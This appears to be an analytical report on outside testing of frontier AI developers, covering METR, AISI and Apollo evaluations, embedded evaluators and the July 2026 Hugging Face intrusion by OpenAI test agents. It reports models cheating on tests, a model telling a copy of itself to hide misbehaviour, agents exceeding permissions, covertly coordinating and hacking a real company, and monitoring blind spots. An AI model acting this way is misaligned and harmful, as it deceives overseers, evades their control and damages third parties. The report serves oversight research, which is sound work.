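Four organisations do much of this work. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The other two are government bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

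A typical evaluation begins when the developer gives the evaluator an early version of the model. They agree on the risks to test, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that evaluators in these two areas test the model both with and without its safeguards, since safeguards can hide what the model can do. Some evaluators also read the model's raw reasoning, which may reveal that it is deliberately underperforming. The evaluator reports to the developer, which often publishes a summary in the model's system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks.

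OpenAI also gives outsiders narrower tasks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts devised their own scenarios, tried them on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and scored how much its answers would help a novice. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI did the retraining itself to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It asked outsiders to review its methods because few of them have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment.

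OpenAI offers all evaluators payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the result. Evaluators also sign confidentiality agreements. Under sample contract terms that OpenAI published, anything an evaluator learns from an unreleased model is confidential, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish it. These restrictions loosen once the model is public, so OpenAI has the most control over a finding before release, when the finding could still affect whether the model is released.

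The testing schedule can be very tight. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. AISI published its results on 1 December, two weeks after the public began using the model.

Government evaluators also depend on the developers' cooperation. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. OpenAI did provide GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

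In the United States, the main concerns are independence and secrecy. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing what the centre's recent evaluations found, or whether any developer acted on them.

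### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot assessment.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need, so a model with a ten-hour time horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

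GPT-5.6 Sol made this difficult because it often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, its interim submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, though it noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect the rate.

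The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs:

| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper bound of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

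Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a human 40 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The rule for counting cheating therefore determines whether the model's time horizon is below or above 40 hours.

None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for problems it avoided. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

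METR nevertheless concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It inferred that the model could not fully automate AI research and development and fell below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The inference is reasonable but much weaker than an independent measurement, because the scores came from the company under review and extrapolating from the trend would miss a model that had jumped well ahead of it.

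The best-supported finding was that the model misbehaved. METR saw it cheat and reason about the test environment. OpenAI also disclosed incidents from its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these fairly obvious problems, because it thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR acknowledged that, by this argument, it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

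Pre-release testing seems to offer reassurance only about misbehaviour that is easy to see. In *AuditBench*, the same auditor's detection rate varied greatly across kinds of planted behaviour, so success with obvious problems is weak evidence that an auditor would find hidden ones. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not determine whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

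OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it understood the review to cover only confidential information and changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The UK institute's network test

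AISI got a much clearer result from two later OpenAI models. The institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest one so far. AISI had planted a route for the model to find in an earlier range, but it planted none in Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

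| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

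This is strong evidence that the models can break into a network of this kind. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The test conditions limit what else the result can show. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do with the models. The network had automated defences but no security staff responding to the attack, so AISI could not tell whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

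AISI blocked internet access throughout the test, which made it less realistic but safer. In July 2026, during a different evaluation of OpenAI models, AISI's security monitoring had detected unusual data transfers, and OpenAI says AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. OpenAI gives its "Critical" cybersecurity rating to a model that, without human help, can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. Because of the setup error, however, the results are better evidence about moving through a network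 than about getting into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

Another evaluator, Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, found a similar increase using different tests. It gave both models challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. A fault in AISI's network is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the models.

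### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Evaluators call getting a model to perform at its full ability "elicitation", and doing it badly makes a capable model look weak.

Too few attempts can have the same effect. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range, the model completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes. AISI let the strongest models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and an evaluator with a lower token limit might have stopped before the model finished.

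A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and obeys its instructions in all of those. The evaluator will see it break them in only 1% of tests. The bias can also go the other way, because a model may attack a network it recognises as simulated more freely than a real one. This makes it harder to interpret AISI's September 2026 finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the target's software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The rate may be different in real use.

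Evaluators with access to a model's raw reasoning can check whether it writes that it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

Cheating, by contrast, can make a weak model look capable, so a success is convincing only if the evaluator has checked how the model achieved it. If METR had accepted every correct-looking answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have reported a time horizon more than 20 times as long as its usual method gives. AISI's account of how the Astra models got in is therefore an important part of its evidence, especially given the setup error.

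Tests also stop being informative when models solve all the tasks or none of them. Zero Energy can now separate the two Astra models only by time and cost. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 small, self-contained challenges at least once, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, so those cannot yet show any difference between the two.

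AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9. To estimate the ceiling, AISI would need a harder network that the models sometimes fail to break into. Zero Energy took five months to build, about as long as OpenAI took to go from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, so evaluators may struggle to keep harder tests ready.

### What outside findings have changed

The best-documented changes are to safeguards. From May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tested them again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes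 in the product, in how OpenAI enforced its rules or in the training of its filters. AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

VentureBeat reports that before ChatGPT Agent's launch, 16 biosafety researchers in OpenAI's testing network also submitted 110 attempts to get around its safeguards. Sixteen of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the findings helped its engineers fix problems before release. For gpt-oss, outside reviewers persuaded OpenAI to change how it retrained the model for its worst-case tests. OpenAI also published which of their recommendations it had rejected and why.

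CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it found a more serious problem when it ran its security tests on the released version. It found two weaknesses that it at first thought attackers could not exploit. It later combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

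Most of these accounts come from OpenAI, which has more reason to publicise a problem it fixed quickly than one it ignored. They show that outside testing can improve a product, but not how often it does.

Cases in which an outside evaluator changed a risk rating or a release date are harder to find. OpenAI had already said, based on its own preliminary tests, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI's published results then supported that rating. After AISI's test, OpenAI launched Astra with tighter cyber safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted fuller access, but the timing does not show that the test caused these changes.

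In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The delay shows that a leading developer can postpone a release to improve safeguards, but it is evidence for outside testing only if an outside finding prompted it.

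Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, AISI found that the model could complete a full simulated attack on a company network, though only one with no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In six hours of expert testing, AISI also found a general way around the safeguards meant to keep this ability from ordinary users. OpenAI released the model without waiting for an outside evaluator to confirm a fix.

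OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final version, and argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. It accepts that the fix may have been effective, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts.

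In 2025, by contrast, AISI had been able to retest each fix. Another round of testing on GPT-5.5 could have been fairly short, since AISI had needed only six hours to find the original problem. If AISI had found no other problem in that time, the result would have been better evidence than the developer's assurance alone, though not proof that the safeguards were sound.

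## Reviewing a frontier developer from inside the company

Frontier developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so a model could do serious harm before outsiders finish the usual pre-release tests. A January 2025 METR article, listed in its *Updates*, argues that such tests are therefore inadequate for managing this risk. In 2026 METR and a few other evaluators began reviewing how developers use and monitor their models, as well as what the models can do. All these reviews have been voluntary.

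### What a test of one model leaves out

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise inside the company. For example, an AI agent that writes code for a developer could try to tamper with the training of its successor. Its success would depend partly on whether the company monitored that agent and whether staff responded to an alert. An evaluator who has only the finished model can't check either. Apollo Research also points out that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and records of its ordinary work inside the company would help with that problem.

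Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument. But the point about internal use is hard to dispute. A company review can also take place on a regular schedule, unlike a pre-release test, which happens only when a developer has something to release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic company reviews as much more promising for risks from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

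### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first review of this kind, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report.

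The report asks whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity:

| Question | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Could agents do it? | They completed some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth, strategy and anticipating an opponent |
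| Would they try? | They routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no serious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Would anyone stop them? | Monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and it could fail |

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

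The reassuring part of this conclusion rests on two observations. The agents were bad at stealth, and to solve hard problems they had to write out their reasoning, which monitors could read. METR based the second observation partly on information from the companies about the models' architecture, which outside testers don't normally get. The evidence for the first is weaker, because a model could deliberately do badly on a stealth test to seem harmless. METR also expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop within months, so the report is of little use for judging the models these companies were using by December. Separately, METR says one of its researchers found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents during three weeks inside the company.

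### What the companies could keep out of the report

METR acknowledges that a company could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. A reader who sees four companies named therefore can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

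METR also says that, because it needed good relations with the companies, it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim is not improper, but METR decided which claims were too weak while hoping to work with the same companies again, and outsiders cannot check those decisions. The lack of comparisons is probably a greater loss to readers, because a regulator or customer would want to know which company had the worst monitoring.

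METR stands by its conclusions, and the terms for this report were better than those for some later work. In June, a month after the report came out, OpenAI still had the right to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. METR reads a fuller private version, asks questions and publishes its own opinion. In the four reviews below, it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but disputed parts of the argument.

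| Date of review | Subject | METR on the risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | The models might hide bad intentions without writing about them |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The model might have recognised Anthropic's tests |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | The evidence in the report did not establish this |
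| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Low | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

The clearest correction came in the first review. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing about them, which makes its reasoning less useful as a warning. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about this kind of training pressure. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

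During that review, METR's list of criticisms fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some issues on the final list were new, so the drop does not show exactly how many were fixed. METR had also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a weak check.

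In March 2026, METR (2026) noted some low-severity misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident that the risk was low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The May review examined a survey that Anthropic had used as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

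Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. It saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Following up on only the high answers could still bias the result, because Anthropic did not similarly invite employees who had underestimated the model to reconsider.

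METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research. A model that only its developer uses has no such public record, so an evaluator would have to rely much more on the company's own evidence, which METR had found inadequate in this case.

The November review compared what Anthropic had written privately with what it had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that a larger speedup seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's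 Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public wording sounded more certain than the private estimate, though it was not false, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference.

All four reviews support Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk. The risk may well have been low each time, but the reviews therefore do not show what would happen if METR thought a model was dangerous and Anthropic disagreed. In May, Anthropic still had a general right to veto METR's review, but it did not use that right and removed nothing.

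### The arrangement at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that the company had started giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

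Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture's independence is doubtful. Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Accenture is the largest user of its coding agent, Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money for evaluations should come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet.

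METR's most detailed work inside Anthropic so far is an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It ran from 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new access, to 29 October. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

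METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of this acceleration.

The published measurements leave a lot of room for doubt:

| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
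| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern that people worried about a race between AI companies might share. But the redactions mean that outsiders must largely trust METR's judgement. The redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

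METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which the Frontier Risk Report's rules did not guarantee. The table shows readers that the published numbers are only part of the evidence, but they can't tell whether the rest would make the estimate of two look too high or too low.

### The narrower arrangements at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot.

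| Assessor | Subject | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and later its monitoring | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
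| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks, starting in December, so it is too early for results. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's role seems closer to consulting than to auditing.

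Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about it. This removes much of the public benefit of embedding, since outsiders have no other way to learn about internal models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

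Conversations with employees are also restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. This may deter employees who want to report a problem quietly.

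Even if an employee speaks, Apollo Research can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over evidence about its own conduct.

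OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Depending on the assessment, their access can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and records of suspicious behaviour, none of which an ordinary pre-release tester could expect to see.

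### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI sought control over publication, as Reuters reported in October, because they were worried about trade secrets. Evaluators also have to protect confidential material from theft. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes no sensitive information leaked.

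The agreements that followed put some useful limits on this control. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. OpenAI agreed not to ask Apollo Research for redactions just because a finding was unfavourable. Both companies let evaluators say when redactions affect their conclusions. But a company can usually describe damaging evidence as commercially sensitive, and readers can't check whether that was the real reason for a redaction. It would help if someone with no stake in the company's success, such as a regulator, could read the redacted passages and rule on disputes. Transluce can take its disagreements to the OpenAI board committee, which is a step in that direction, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

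Delaying publication raises a similar problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay is sensible for a security weakness that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's risk assessment was too optimistic, especially if the company releases or starts using the model in the meantime.

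### Whether embedding is worth its costs

The best argument for embedding is that it lets evaluators see evidence a company would not think or choose to include in a report. METR could compare private estimates with public claims, and the assessors at OpenAI can examine models during training, when developers can still correct problems easily. Embedded evaluators can also ask follow-up questions the same day, which matters when companies change their models every few months.

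It is less clear how much of this requires working inside the company. METR found the wrong answer about training pressure and the miscounted survey response by reading documents and corresponding with staff, under arrangements that began before anyone had promised employee-like access. Embedding reviewers is more likely to help find problems that nobody has written down, but public evidence that it does so is still very limited.

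The main drawback is that METR depends on the company for access. METR says it does not accept payment for this work and that by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A developer could not easily cut off its funding, but could still end its access. Few other evaluators could replace it. Because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, an error in its methods or excessive caution about offending them could affect what the public hears about both companies.

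Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Of these, access has improved most so far. The published terms let evaluators criticise a developer, within limits, but not stop a training run or postpone a release.

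## Comparing an evaluation with what happened next: the Hugging Face attack

Outside evaluators of frontier developers rarely find out whether their judgements were right. METR got a chance to find out in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About two weeks earlier, METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and had partly vouched for OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour.

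### The sequence of events

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

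| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on the package service |
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | METR publishes its note on GPT-5.6 Sol; the same day, agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the package service |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they let the test continue |
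| 5 July | Staff discover the administrator access and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to link its agents to the attack |
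| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI therefore learned a week after the attack ended that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

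OpenAI's response to the earlier warnings seems to have been at least as weak as its monitoring. On 27 June, staff worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After the July shutdown, OpenAI closed some of the holes and restarted its cybersecurity tests within two days. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. It also admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

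### How METR's judgement holds up

In its June note, METR took OpenAI's detection of fairly obvious misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour. METR credited three practices: OpenAI avoided training its models against their written reasoning, monitored internal use extensively and told METR about incidents.

The attack is evidence against that inference, but weaker evidence than the dates alone suggest. An unreleased research model, which METR had not evaluated, was responsible for about 95% of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. METR had also warned that a pre-release test cannot validate a company's monitoring, and events confirmed this. They also confirmed METR's best-supported finding, that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheats on tests, since the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on one.

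The inference still had a weakness that was visible in June. METR could see only the incidents that OpenAI had noticed and chosen to share, so it could not tell how many OpenAI had missed. By the time METR published, agents had been leaving messages for one another for six weeks. METR does not mention this in its note, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had told METR.

METR's evidence may also have come from the wrong kind of work. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, and paid less attention to research work such as tests and training runs. Good monitoring of coding agents would not show that OpenAI could catch misbehaviour in a cybersecurity test. An evaluator who wants to vouch for a company's monitoring should find out which activities it covers, and ideally plant misbehaviour in each to measure how much the company catches.

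OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the attack, so the claim is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, which did not happen on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

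METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, warned that agents inside a major developer could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and that warning has held up better. It is debatable whether the July attack counts as one, because OpenAI launched the agents itself. But hundreds of them worked together for days without its permission and largely without its knowledge.

### The outside inquiry

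An investigation after an incident can serve some of the purposes of an audit. The investigators already know that something went wrong, so they can concentrate on what happened and why earlier checks did not prevent it. At OpenAI, the investigators answered agreed questions and did not judge the company against stated criteria, so the inquiry was not strictly an audit.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents, and, at OpenAI's request, whether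 the design of ExploitGym contributed.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack, and ended with about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. With the extra data, they corrected some of their mistakes. Until the third visit, for instance, they thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. It usually referred to an agent that coordinated much of the cheating.

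They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the message-board activity, and records of a little over 90% of the activity itself. Other auditors could use this method to check a company's claim that it has handed over everything relevant. The safeguard is incomplete because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

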